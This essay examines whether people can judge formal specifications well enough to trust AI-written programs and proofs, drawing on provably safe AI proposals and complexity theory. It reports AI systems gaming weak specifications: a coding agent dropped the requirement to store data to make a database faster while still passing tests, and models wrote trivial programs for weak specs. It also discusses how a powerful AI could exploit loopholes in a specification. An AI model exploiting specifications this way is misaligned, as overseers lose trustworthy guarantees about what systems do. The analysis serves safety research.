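# Is judging a formal specification easier than writing one?

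## Specifications, proofs and what people meant

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, of what a program must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input it could receive. Most programmers test instead. In an example from Computer Things' *A Very Brief Intro to Formal Methods (aka my job)* (2020), a programmer gives a sorting routine the list [2, 1, 3] and checks that it returns [1, 2, 3]. This test doesn't show what the routine does with any other list.

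Such proofs have stayed rare because they take far more human labour than programming does, but AI is changing that. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked them to write the programs and proofs. At least one model succeeded on each of 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and models have improved a great deal since. Once machines write both the program and the proof, people remain responsible for the specification, and proposals for provably safe AI depend on them handling it well.

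### The parts of a formal guarantee

Every specification has an intent behind it, which is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not they have put it into words. The specification expresses some of that intent in a formal language, usually as a precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. The program is the code that runs. The proof is a formal argument that the program meets the specification, and the proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules.

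Bursuc and colleagues define most of these parts in much the same way, and add the context, which is easy to overlook. The meaning of a postcondition containing the word "sorted" depends on how "sorted" is defined, possibly in another file. That definition is part of the specification, so someone who reads only the postcondition hasn't read the whole specification.

Edsger Dijkstra called a program on its own "half a conjecture" in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). The specification is the other half. The full conjecture is that the program meets its specification, and a machine can check a proof of that.

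Lean, a language in which people write both mathematics and verified software, shows most clearly how far that check extends. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. A blue double check mark in the editor means that Lean's checker has accepted a proof of the theorem beside it. The mark can appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is incomplete, so the next check lists every axiom the proof depends on. After that, a separate tool replays the stored proof from scratch. The strictest check is for cases such as proof competitions with large prizes or proofs from an unaligned AI. It builds the proof in a sandbox, can run it through independently written checkers, and compares the theorem with a copy of the statement that someone wrote beforehand in a trusted environment.

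Each step rules out more ways for a bad proof to pass, but all of them assume that the formal statement matches its intended meaning. According to the manual, even after the strictest check, a user must still trust that the logic is sound, the comparison tool and the sandbox work, the checkers do not all share a bug, and nobody made an error in writing the statement. These assumptions, with the definitions behind the statement and any model of the environment, make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. Adding another checker makes a shared bug less likely but does not help with a mistaken statement, because every checker receives the same one.

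Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification matches the intent. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the usual way of telling them apart to the computer scientist Barry Boehm, who in 1984 contrasted "am I building the product right?" (verification) with "am I building the right product?" (validation). Boehm's second question is about the product as a whole, but if the product has been proved to meet its specification and the rest of the trusted base is correct, a wrong product means a wrong specification.

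In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, Dijkstra described the specification as a firewall between the people who build a program and the people who use it. Mathematics can in principle settle whether the program meets the specification, which is the builders' concern. Users need to know whether a tool that meets the specification suits its surroundings. Dijkstra judged this second question nearly always too vague for scientific treatment, because hardly anyone has a formal definition of those surroundings. He declined to rank one question above the other, but advised scientists to stick to the first. That is reasonable advice for a scientist choosing what to work on, but anyone who has to decide whether a system is safe to run needs an answer to both.

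### What can go wrong in a specification of sorting

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. Computer Things gives an obvious first specification, that the output is in ascending order. Formally, if position *i* comes before position *j* in the output, then the number at *i* is no greater than the number at *j*.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The proof is trivial, and the checker is right to accept it, because the specification does not require the output to have any connection to the input.

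The standard repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers occurring the same number of times. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines a correct sorting function *f* in this way. For every list *a*,

$$\mathrm{Permutation}(a, f(a)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{sorted}(f(a)).$$

Both clauses are necessary, as the input [2, 1, 2] shows:

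| What the specification requires of the output | Outputs it accepts for [2, 1, 2] | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the postcondition is just "true") | Anything | Vacuous |
| Same length as the input | [0, 0, 0], among others | Too weak |
| Ascending order | The empty list, among others | Too weak |
| A rearrangement of the input | [2, 1, 2], among others | Too weak |
| Ascending order and a rearrangement | [1, 2, 2] only | None |
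| Strictly ascending order and a rearrangement | None | Too strong |

A specification is too weak when it allows behaviour people didn't want, and too strong when it rejects behaviour they did want. The research literature often calls the first fault incompleteness and the second unsoundness. One specification can have both faults. For example, a specification for sorting that requires only "strictly ascending order" accepts an empty list as the output for any input, and rejects [1, 2, 2] even when it is the correct output.

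A specification or a proof is vacuous when it succeeds without constraining the system. A postcondition of "true" is the simplest example, and Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for it when they used language models to translate specifications from one formal language to another. A precondition that no input satisfies has the same effect, because the program then has no requirements to meet.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a real counterpart to the same-length row, a specification for a program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. It requires that whenever the program succeeds, the output has as many elements as the input. According to the accompanying comment, this requirement comes from the shape of the code, not the purpose of the program. A program that returned a list of zeros of the right length would pass. A program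 that never succeeded on any input would also pass, because the requirement applies only when the program succeeds.

Weak specifications also occur by accident. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of their originals. In Dafny, the models had responded to weak specifications with trivial programs. The researchers count these programs as correct, and the programs do satisfy the specifications, which were the only standard the models had.

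Specifications that are too strong tend to be noticed sooner, because somebody tries to write the program and fails, but a careful author can still miss the problem. Chisholm (2023) posted a tutorial on writing specifications in Lean to the Lean community's chat. In one example, Chisholm explains that no program could implement the first version of a sorting specification, and offers a second. Five minutes after the announcement, Mario Carneiro replied that no program could implement the second version either. The specification lets the user supply the comparison that decides which of two elements comes first, but doesn't require that comparison to behave sensibly. If a user supplies one under which no element may precede any other, no list of two elements counts as sorted.

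The prose explaining a specification can be wrong even when the formal text is right. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on specifications in Lean, gives the correct two-part definition of sorting, but then says that without the ordering clause, a program returning the empty list would satisfy the rearrangement clause. That is true only when the input is also empty. A program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the clause for every input. Lean can check the chapter's definitions and proofs, but not the English explanations that most readers will rely on.

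Even the specification that the table marks as faultless is faultless only for a certain intent. It doesn't limit running time, and Software Foundations deliberately leaves efficiency aside. It also doesn't cover the rest of the system. Computer Things describes a routine that sorts an array in place while another part of the program changes the same array, so the numbers may be out of order again before the routine finishes. The same two clauses would be too weak for someone who cares about speed or concurrent changes.

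### Precise about the wrong thing

In the sorting example, everybody knows what sorting is, and the difficulty is getting all of it into the formula. Other requests are unclear before anyone formalises them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write the program for the first reading. Either reading can be specified exactly, and a machine could write a program for either, with a proof that any checker would accept.

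Suppose the user meant the second reading and received the first. The specification leaves nothing undefined and contains no logical error. Measured against this user's intent, though, it is too weak, because it admits [1, 2, 3, 4], and too strong, because it rejects [1, 3, 4]. Whether a specification is too weak or too strong therefore depends on what somebody wanted as well as on the formal text.

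The same ambiguity occurs in a published test set for AI-written specifications. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examines a task whose English description asks for a function that "removes all duplicates" from a list and returns the result in ascending order. The official specification requires keeping one copy of each value, so a program that meets it returns [2, 5] when given [5, 2, 2, 5]. If the phrase instead means removing every value that appears more than once, the right answer is the empty list, the same output that looked absurd for sorting.

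Software Foundations tells its students that they cannot prove they have the right specification, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." To gain confidence, it recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. For sorting, one version might compare neighbouring elements and the other might compare every pair. This is a good way to catch slips of the pen, but it would not have helped with the duplicates. The AI-written specification that *Beyond Type-checking* compares with the official one uses quite different clauses but is equivalent to it, because both adopt the same reading of the English. Proving that the two agree would not help a user who meant the other reading.

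Lahiri also writes a two-clause postcondition for the second reading: every element of the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every element that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. This distinguishes the two readings, as Lahiri intended. But it counts occurrences only in the input, so a specification for removing duplicates accepts the output [4, 3, 1, 1] for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], even though 1 appears twice. Many readers will have missed this, although the postcondition is only two lines long.

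In this field, an oracle is a reliable source on whether a given behaviour or specification is right. Lahiri argues that the only oracle for a specification is the user.

### The generation–verification gap

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. AI researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, where "verification" means any way of checking a candidate answer, from a glance to a proof. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to two older distinctions. Psychologists distinguish recall from recognition. For example, a person who cannot recall a former classmate's name will usually recognise it on hearing it. Computer scientists distinguish finding a solution from checking one.

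*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a standard example of the mathematical version, the Hamiltonian cycle. In a network of points, some of them joined by lines, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points only requires confirming that no point repeats and that each of the 20 steps follows a line. Finding a route by trial and error may require working through some 60 million billion orderings. Cleverer methods do better, but unless P = NP, no method is fast on all networks. In the paper's experiment, a small language model trained to tell valid routes from invalid ones learned to do so without learning to produce valid routes itself.

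*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone who can check answers can also generate them, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the two tasks differ in the work the search takes. The search does not always take much work. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, anybody can draw two networks that differ in structure, perhaps by giving one an extra line, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by somebody else differ in structure can take a great deal of work.

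A specification is also an answer, in this case to the question of what people want from the system. According to Computer Things, writing the correct one is much of the difficulty. Someone also has to judge whether it matches the intent, which no proof checker can do. Judging can be quick. A finished specification of sorting is two short clauses, and Carneiro needed five minutes to find the flaw in Chisholm's. But flaws can also be easy to miss. "The output is in ascending order" looks right until someone notices that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Is judging whether a specification matches the intent also easier than writing one that does?

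## The argument that people need only check the specification

No single author sets out the whole argument for provably safe AI, but between them its supporters make five claims:

1. Proofs are hard to find and cheap to check.
2. So people can let an AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof.
3. What remains for people is the specification.
4. People, with help from AI, can tell whether the specification is right.
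5. So people can trust systems they don't understand.

### Why the AI doesn't have to be trustworthy

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length: *k* symbols can form $k^n$ strings of length *n*. Checking a finished proof can take an amount of work that grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics with a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. They expected AI to make the search for proofs manageable partly by breaking them into pieces. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible combinations, but splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices each reduces the total to about two million.

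A proof checker checks only the steps of a proof, so nobody needs to know where the proof came from. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms, turn them into ordinary software, and attach a proof that the software meets its specification. Computer scientists call the result proof-carrying code. Under this proposal, chips would run only such code, and AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

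Both men also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which ranks ways of verifying an AI system on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 9 covers any sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a formal proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. According to a footnote, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as confirming that something is a needle is much easier than finding it in a haystack. People therefore don't need to read the system or its proof, only to understand the few hundred lines of the program that checks the proof. Tegmark used the same comparison in a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

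Engineers have since applied the argument to ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* for a checker of a few thousand lines, with independent versions in other languages as a cross-check, so that people don't have to trust anything else, including the AI.

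This part of the argument is sound if the proof checker is correct. An untrustworthy AI may fail to produce a proof, but the checker will reject any invalid proof it submits.

### What remains for people

Tegmark and Omohundro describe four steps for producing proof-carrying code: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, creating the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They want the specification to stay "in the hands of humans", with artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) helping to make sure it covers every desirable property. They judge that "the two really hard steps are 3 and 4", the code and the proof.

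That was a fair description of where the labour went. Kleppmann cites seL4, an operating system core that a team had formally verified by 2009. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If AI takes over writing the code and the proof, the specification becomes the largest job left, even if it is no harder than before.

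Both software authors accept this. Kleppmann expects that "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification", and de Moura calls specification "the core engineering discipline" of the future. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does formal verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to specification, modelling, and the choice of assumptions.

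Modelling matters most for AI systems that act in the world. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification *if the world behaves as the model predicts*. Guaranteeing that a robot never injures anybody therefore requires a model that correctly predicts which movements cause injuries, even if the specification is perfect.

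The same authors give a simple way of allowing for such errors. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, over $n$ steps. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, the chance that a thousand steps are all correct is about 37%. So people have to check more than the specification. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British government research programme on these ideas, that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to understand and audit both.

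The division of labour can also break down while the AI is working on the proof. De Moura describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean with very little guidance. The main theorem is that compressing any data *d* at any level *ℓ* and then decompressing the result gives back the original:

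$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell)) = d.$$

The condition on the left limits the theorem to data smaller than about a gigabyte. Nobody asked for this limit. Claude chose it because it was enough to finish the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit does little harm and is easy to see, but it is part of the specification, which people were supposed to be responsible for.

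The theorem is also too weak to specify compression completely. It would still be true if both programs returned their input unchanged, and no file would get smaller. The project also used zlib's existing test suite. In later work on the project, AI agents kept changing the code to make it faster. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how benchmarks measured the speed while the proof protected the data.

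### Who writes the specification and who audits it

Supporters of the claim that people can tell whether a specification is right give people different jobs. In Tegmark's talk, a person writes the formal specification and AI does the rest. Kleppmann imagines AI helping to write the specification and translating between formal and natural language. He accepts that subtleties could get lost in translation and calls this "a manageable risk", without estimating how large it is. De Moura suggests that a person and an AI write a simple, slow program together and use it as the specification for a fast one. He also expects AI to explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them.

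Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale, according to how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Formal rules that people write by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
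| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A combination of formal parts that AI synthesises and people audit |
| 6 | Formal rules that people write by hand, for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

At level 5, AI writes the specification and people only check it, so the argument depends most directly here on specifications being easier to check than to write. People who write a specification themselves have at least had to think through what they want, whereas an auditor at level 5 may see the requirements for the first time when the AI presents them.

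The ranking is not evidence that such an audit would work, because it assumes success. An audit that goes part by part can also miss what a specification leaves out. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order, for example, is too weak because it lacks a clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. An auditor who examines the ordering clause will find nothing wrong with it, since the output of a sorting program should be in ascending order. To find the fault, the auditor also has to ask what else the specification should contain.

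AI might help people check a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and produce cases where two candidates differ. Such cases would work well for the ambiguous request to remove duplicates, because a user who can't read either formula can still say which of the two resulting lists they wanted. But this requires a person or an AI to have already thought of the second interpretation.

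Ammann treats how much such help improves people's judgement as a question for experiment. The programme aims to produce tools that help people put their goals into words, move between those goals and formal text, and find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It moved £18 million to this work from a budget for training AI models, after AI progressed faster than its planners had expected. Ammann writes that if the work on human–AI interaction succeeds, a small team will be able to steer, audit and trust the output of a much larger fleet of AI agents. The ability to judge specifications with AI's help is therefore still a goal of the programme, due by the end of 2027.

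### What cheap proof-checking leaves open

Miranda (2026) states the claim most directly in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The example is Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2). The theorem fits on one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages and few people could check it. If Lean has accepted a proof, a reader has to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the theorem, a task Miranda calls "dramatically cheaper than checking a proof".

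Checking the specification is surely less work than checking hundreds of pages of mathematics, but it could still be hard. Miranda also calls the task "still not trivial", and considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof.

Kleppmann similarly says that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing the proof by hand, and de Moura says it is easier than writing the optimised program. All these comparisons can be true even if people get specifications wrong too often to rely on them. They compare work on the specification with work on the program or the proof, whereas the argument depends on people judging the specification *correctly*. They also don't compare judging a specification with writing one.

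Easy proof checking doesn't help people judge whether a specification says what they want, because a proof checker receives only the specification, the program and the proof. If two users submit the same three texts but want different things, the checker gives them the same result, although the specification may be right for one and wrong for the other. The same limit applies in mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean can accept an AI's formal translation of a text even when the translation doesn't preserve the original meaning.

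Proofs provide some indirect evidence about specifications. De Moura points out that a failed proof can reveal wrong assumptions, and that attempting a proof makes the specification sharper. This works well for specifications so strong that no program can meet them. But a proof is easier when the specification is too weak, which is a problem for safety because weak specifications are the ones that allow unwanted behaviour.

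Dalrymple and colleagues propose another use of proof as evidence, in a plan for training AI to translate mathematics into formal language. They would count a translation as correct if an AI can prove the formal statement and the statement is as useful as its informal counterpart in proving other results. The usefulness requirement should remove many empty translations, because a trivially true statement rarely helps to prove anything else. A theorem with one unnecessary condition, like the size limit on the compression theorem, would be harder to catch because it is still provable and useful for nearly every purpose. Some errors of this kind may be tolerable in training data, but they are harder to accept in the specification of a system that people will trust because of the proof.

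The second claim in the argument, that the AI may be untrustworthy, also makes the fourth harder to satisfy. A human programmer who receives a weak specification of sorting will normally write a sorting program anyway, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. People can't rely on an untrusted AI to fill such gaps, so the specification itself has to exclude every unwanted behaviour. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data, and still passed its tests. A proof would have stopped the agent only if the specification had included that requirement.

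Tegmark and Omohundro themselves insist on planning for a superintelligent adversary of this kind. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The same reasoning applies to a specification that permits some harmful behaviour. A powerful AI may find that behaviour, and can then supply a valid proof that it has met the specification.

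### How much the authors claim

None of these authors claims that specifications are easy in general. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with narrower ones, such as keeping out anyone without valid login credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. They also expect "enormous work" on designing rules that meet human needs and finding ways to update them when conditions change. Kleppmann says that reading and writing formal specifications takes expertise and careful thought.

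Dalrymple and colleagues describe the difficulties most fully. They note that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, but that the task gets harder as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Words such as "harm" have disputed edge cases. An engineer can specify something easier to measure instead, but a measure that normally tracks the real goal may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it. They therefore warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially with an AI that is good at planning. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, because any single one may be inadequate.

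Even an imperfect formal specification is useful because regulators and other outsiders can examine and dispute it, which is much harder to do with goals that exist only inside a trained neural network. De Moura makes a similar point about medical devices and voting systems, where people may disagree about what counts as correct. A written specification lets everyone see which definition of correctness the system uses, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

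The conclusions are bolder than these concessions suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody bothers to read AI-written code, just as programmers today rarely read the machine code their compilers produce. Both conclusions may hold for a narrow property that people can specify with confidence. To extend them to an AI system acting freely in the world, someone would have to show that people can judge much broader specifications.

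Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most ways of making AI safe share this difficulty, because they also require a formal statement of what the system should do, or at least of what it should optimise. This is a good reason not to abandon formal guarantees for a rival method with the same problem. It helps less when someone is deciding whether to switch on a particular system, because that system's specification has to be right no matter how badly the alternatives do.

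## What makes an answer easy to check, and whether a specification has it

A route through a network and a formal proof are both easy to check because a machine can apply a fixed test to the finished answer, and the test is quick no matter how long the answer took to find. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, defines this property exactly.

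### Questions with witnesses

Take a relation $R(x,w)$ that holds for some pairs of texts and not for others. The text *x* poses a question, such as whether a particular network has a Hamiltonian cycle. The text *w* is a proposed witness, in this case a route. A machine must be able to evaluate the relation quickly, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. This also keeps the witness reasonably short, because the machine has to read it. The answer to the question is yes exactly when some witness passes the test:

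$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \exists w\; R(x,w).$$

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have such a relation. P is the class of questions that a machine can answer quickly without being given a witness. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, and for those questions finding a witness is harder than checking one.

Proof checking fits this pattern. The question is whether a statement has a proof of at most, say, a million symbols. The proof is the witness, and the proof checker evaluates the relation. The length limit matters because the shortest proofs of some short statements are too long for any machine to read.

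The definition guarantees a witness only for yes answers. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that proving a solution exists is typically easier than proving that none does, since finding one is enough. The claim that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is about every possible route, and nobody knows a kind of evidence that would quickly confirm such claims for all networks.

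Some claims about every case do have short witnesses. Cook's example is the claim that a number is prime, meaning that nothing divides it except 1 and itself. Confirming this seems to require trying many possible divisors. A Pratt certificate avoids that by using a theorem, which says that *n* is prime if there is a number *g* such that $g^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*, while $g^{(n-1)/q}$ leaves a different remainder for every prime factor *q* of *n* − 1.

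For *n* = 101, *g* = 2 works. The prime factors of 100 are 2 and 5, and dividing $2^{100}$, $2^{50}$ and $2^{20}$ by 101 leaves remainders of 1, 100 and 95, respectively. These remainders prove that 101 is prime. Trying divisors would be just as easy for such a small number, but it would be infeasible for a number with hundreds of digits, while the certificate would still be quick to check.

### What a specification has to get right

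Treat a behaviour *b* as an input together with the output that a program returns for it. A specification *S* accepts some behaviours and rejects the rest. So does the intent *I*, at least where people have a settled view of what they want. The specification captures the intent when the two always agree:

$$\forall b\;\bigl(S(b) \iff I(b)\bigr).$$

A single behaviour can show that a specification is too weak or too strong, and it often fits on one line, such as input [2, 1, 3] with output []. Confirming that a specification matches what was intended is harder because the claim covers every behaviour, including those nobody has thought of.

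Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the same asymmetry from a programmer's point of view. Keles is fairly confident that a reported bug exists, but much less confident that a system announced as formally verified is correct. A bug report is an "exists" claim, which a person can read and review. A proof is a "for all" claim. A machine can check its steps, but the claim also depends on definitions and a model of the program, and a mistake in any of these can invalidate the whole result. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of a system they have verified, instead of calling whole systems "formally verified".

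Suppose the intent *I* were also a formal text. A machine could then compare *S* and *I* on any behaviour, and sometimes it could prove that they agree on all behaviours, as it can for two definitions of sorting. If specifications can express enough arithmetic, no program can decide for every pair whether they agree. Even when inputs and outputs have limited length, no known kind of proof is always short when two specifications agree. Still, many useful pairs would have proofs of reasonable length, which a proof checker could confirm.

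The definition of NP requires a relation that a machine can evaluate. The intent behind a specification is not a formal text, so a machine cannot test even one behaviour against it. A person has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. Proofs can cover large numbers of cases, but they don't provide that judgement.

### Counting the programs that a specification allows

There are seven lists of at most two elements where each element is 0 or 1: [], [0], [1], [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. All except [1, 0] are in ascending order. If only its results matter, a program that turns each of these lists into one of the seven is a function, and there are $7^7 = 823{,}543$ such functions.

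If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, each of the seven inputs has six acceptable outputs, so $6^7 = 279{,}936$ functions meet it. If it also requires the output to have the same length as the input, the empty list has one acceptable output, each of the two one-element lists has two, and each of the four two-element lists has three, which leaves $1 \times 2^2 \times 3^4 = 324$ functions. Requiring the ascending output to be a rearrangement of the input leaves exactly one function.

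| Requirement on the output | Functions that meet it | Input–output pairs it accepts | Unwanted pairs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven lists | 823,543 | 49 | 42 |
| Ascending order | 279,936 | 42 | 35 |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | 324 | 17 | 10 |
| Ascending order, rearrangement of the input | 1 | 7 | 0 |

One bad function is enough to expose a weak specification. The function that always returns the empty list exposes the ascending-order version, and any function that turns [1] into [0] exposes the same-length version. To approve the final version, a judge must correctly conclude that it excludes all 279,935 other functions whose outputs are in order.

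Because this specification treats each input separately, the judge only has to check the 49 possible pairs of input and output, which a patient person could do in a few minutes. For lists of up to ten decimal digits, though, there are 11,111,111,111 possible inputs and more than $10^{20}$ pairs. Checking them all at one pair per second would take about four trillion years.

People instead reason that every list has only one rearrangement in ascending order, so the specification leaves no choice of output. This one-sentence argument covers lists of every length, but it establishes only that the specification determines the output, which could still be wrong. "Descending order and a rearrangement" also leaves exactly one function, so a computer could count the functions for both specifications and get 1 each time. To choose between them, someone has to know which order the user wanted.

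### Asking for another try

In the blog post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth challenges the general belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wentworth argues that people who believe this have often been thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. In his view, they have learned only that checking is easier than finding *when checking is easy*, which is a much weaker claim.

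Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Such a program is easy to write, but no program can always determine whether a given program halts.

One commenter objects that the post switches tasks. In an NP problem, the solver has to answer a question someone else has set, whereas the person who writes a halting program can choose an easy program. Specifications resemble NP problems because the author has to express an intent that the users already have, but they lack NP's quick test for checking an answer.

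Another commenter compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take a very precise instrument and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can avoid both by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program and receives a baffling one can say "try again". Such a judge needs only to recognise clear successes and can send everything else back. Others suggest demanding a proof along with the program. It is undecidable in general whether a program computes a certain function, but it is easy to check whether a given text proves that it does.

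The objection is that an adversary would look for work that fools the judge, and a judge who has no doubts won't ask for another try. The sand commenter concedes that an attacker can focus on hiding a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but argues that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, which AI systems can do. The commenter cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. Laypeople can quickly recognise the tricks when someone shows them.

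The opponent answers that people would mostly miss flaws that were hard to confirm, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The sand commenter replies that in software, someone can settle the matter by attacking the system. Another participant points out that confirming each reported flaw is still far from confirming that none remain.

Both sides are partly right about specifications, because a flaw can be hard to find even when it is easy to confirm. Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates accepts the output [4, 3, 1, 1], which still contains a duplicate. Anyone shown that output can see the error, but until then the formula looks fine and a judge has no reason to reject it.

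Sand also allows a safety margin, since an extra six inches do no harm. A rule that a machine must keep its distance from people can have a similar margin. Many specifications lack one. If a specification is supposed to capture the whole intent, adding restrictions to be on the safe side eventually makes it too strong.

The judge also can't ask for a proof that the specification matches the intent. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another blog post, illustrates why. A shopper wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values, and an AI offers an apparent mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best. The shopper can't verify the proof because that requires telling correct assumptions about those values from incorrect ones. A proof checker could confirm that every step follows from the assumptions, but the shopper would still have to judge the assumptions.

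The post concludes that choosing a refrigerator is not in NP. A commenter agrees, but thinks complexity theory has little to do with it. The commenter compares the choice with a formal problem that is probably outside NP, counting how many ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make it true. A slow method for that problem is to try every setting and count. The commenter knows no method, even a slow one, for choosing the best refrigerator, because nobody has written down what "best" means. If the shopper could write a formula that scored refrigerators correctly and was quick to compute, the problem would be in P, since a machine could score each one and pick the best.

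The commenter is right, and the point also applies to specifications. Judging a specification falls outside NP because nobody has stated the task in a form to which the theory applies, so this is no evidence that judging one takes an enormous amount of work.

### From a wish to a formula

Computer scientists argued about this missing statement long before AI could write proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, by explaining it to colleagues, reworking it and using it in other results. Nobody, they said, would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

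De Millo and colleagues also raised a logical objection. What people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, so there has to be a transition between them, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". They wanted to know how people who insisted on formal rigour could account for this informal step, though they didn't think it ruled verification out.

De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for real software, and seL4 has since proved them wrong. Their main argument has held up poorly for proofs, because machines can check proofs without people having to read them. But people still have to read specifications, and De Millo and colleagues gave good reasons to expect that few will be willing. Specifications of real systems are long, peculiar and constantly changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example,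 had more than 3,000 pay rates.

According to Keles, readers used to assume that well-known verification projects had not proved something trivial, because the work was demanding and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Those projects also went through extensive peer review and other people built on them, but they still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, so readers can no longer rely on effort and reputation as they did.

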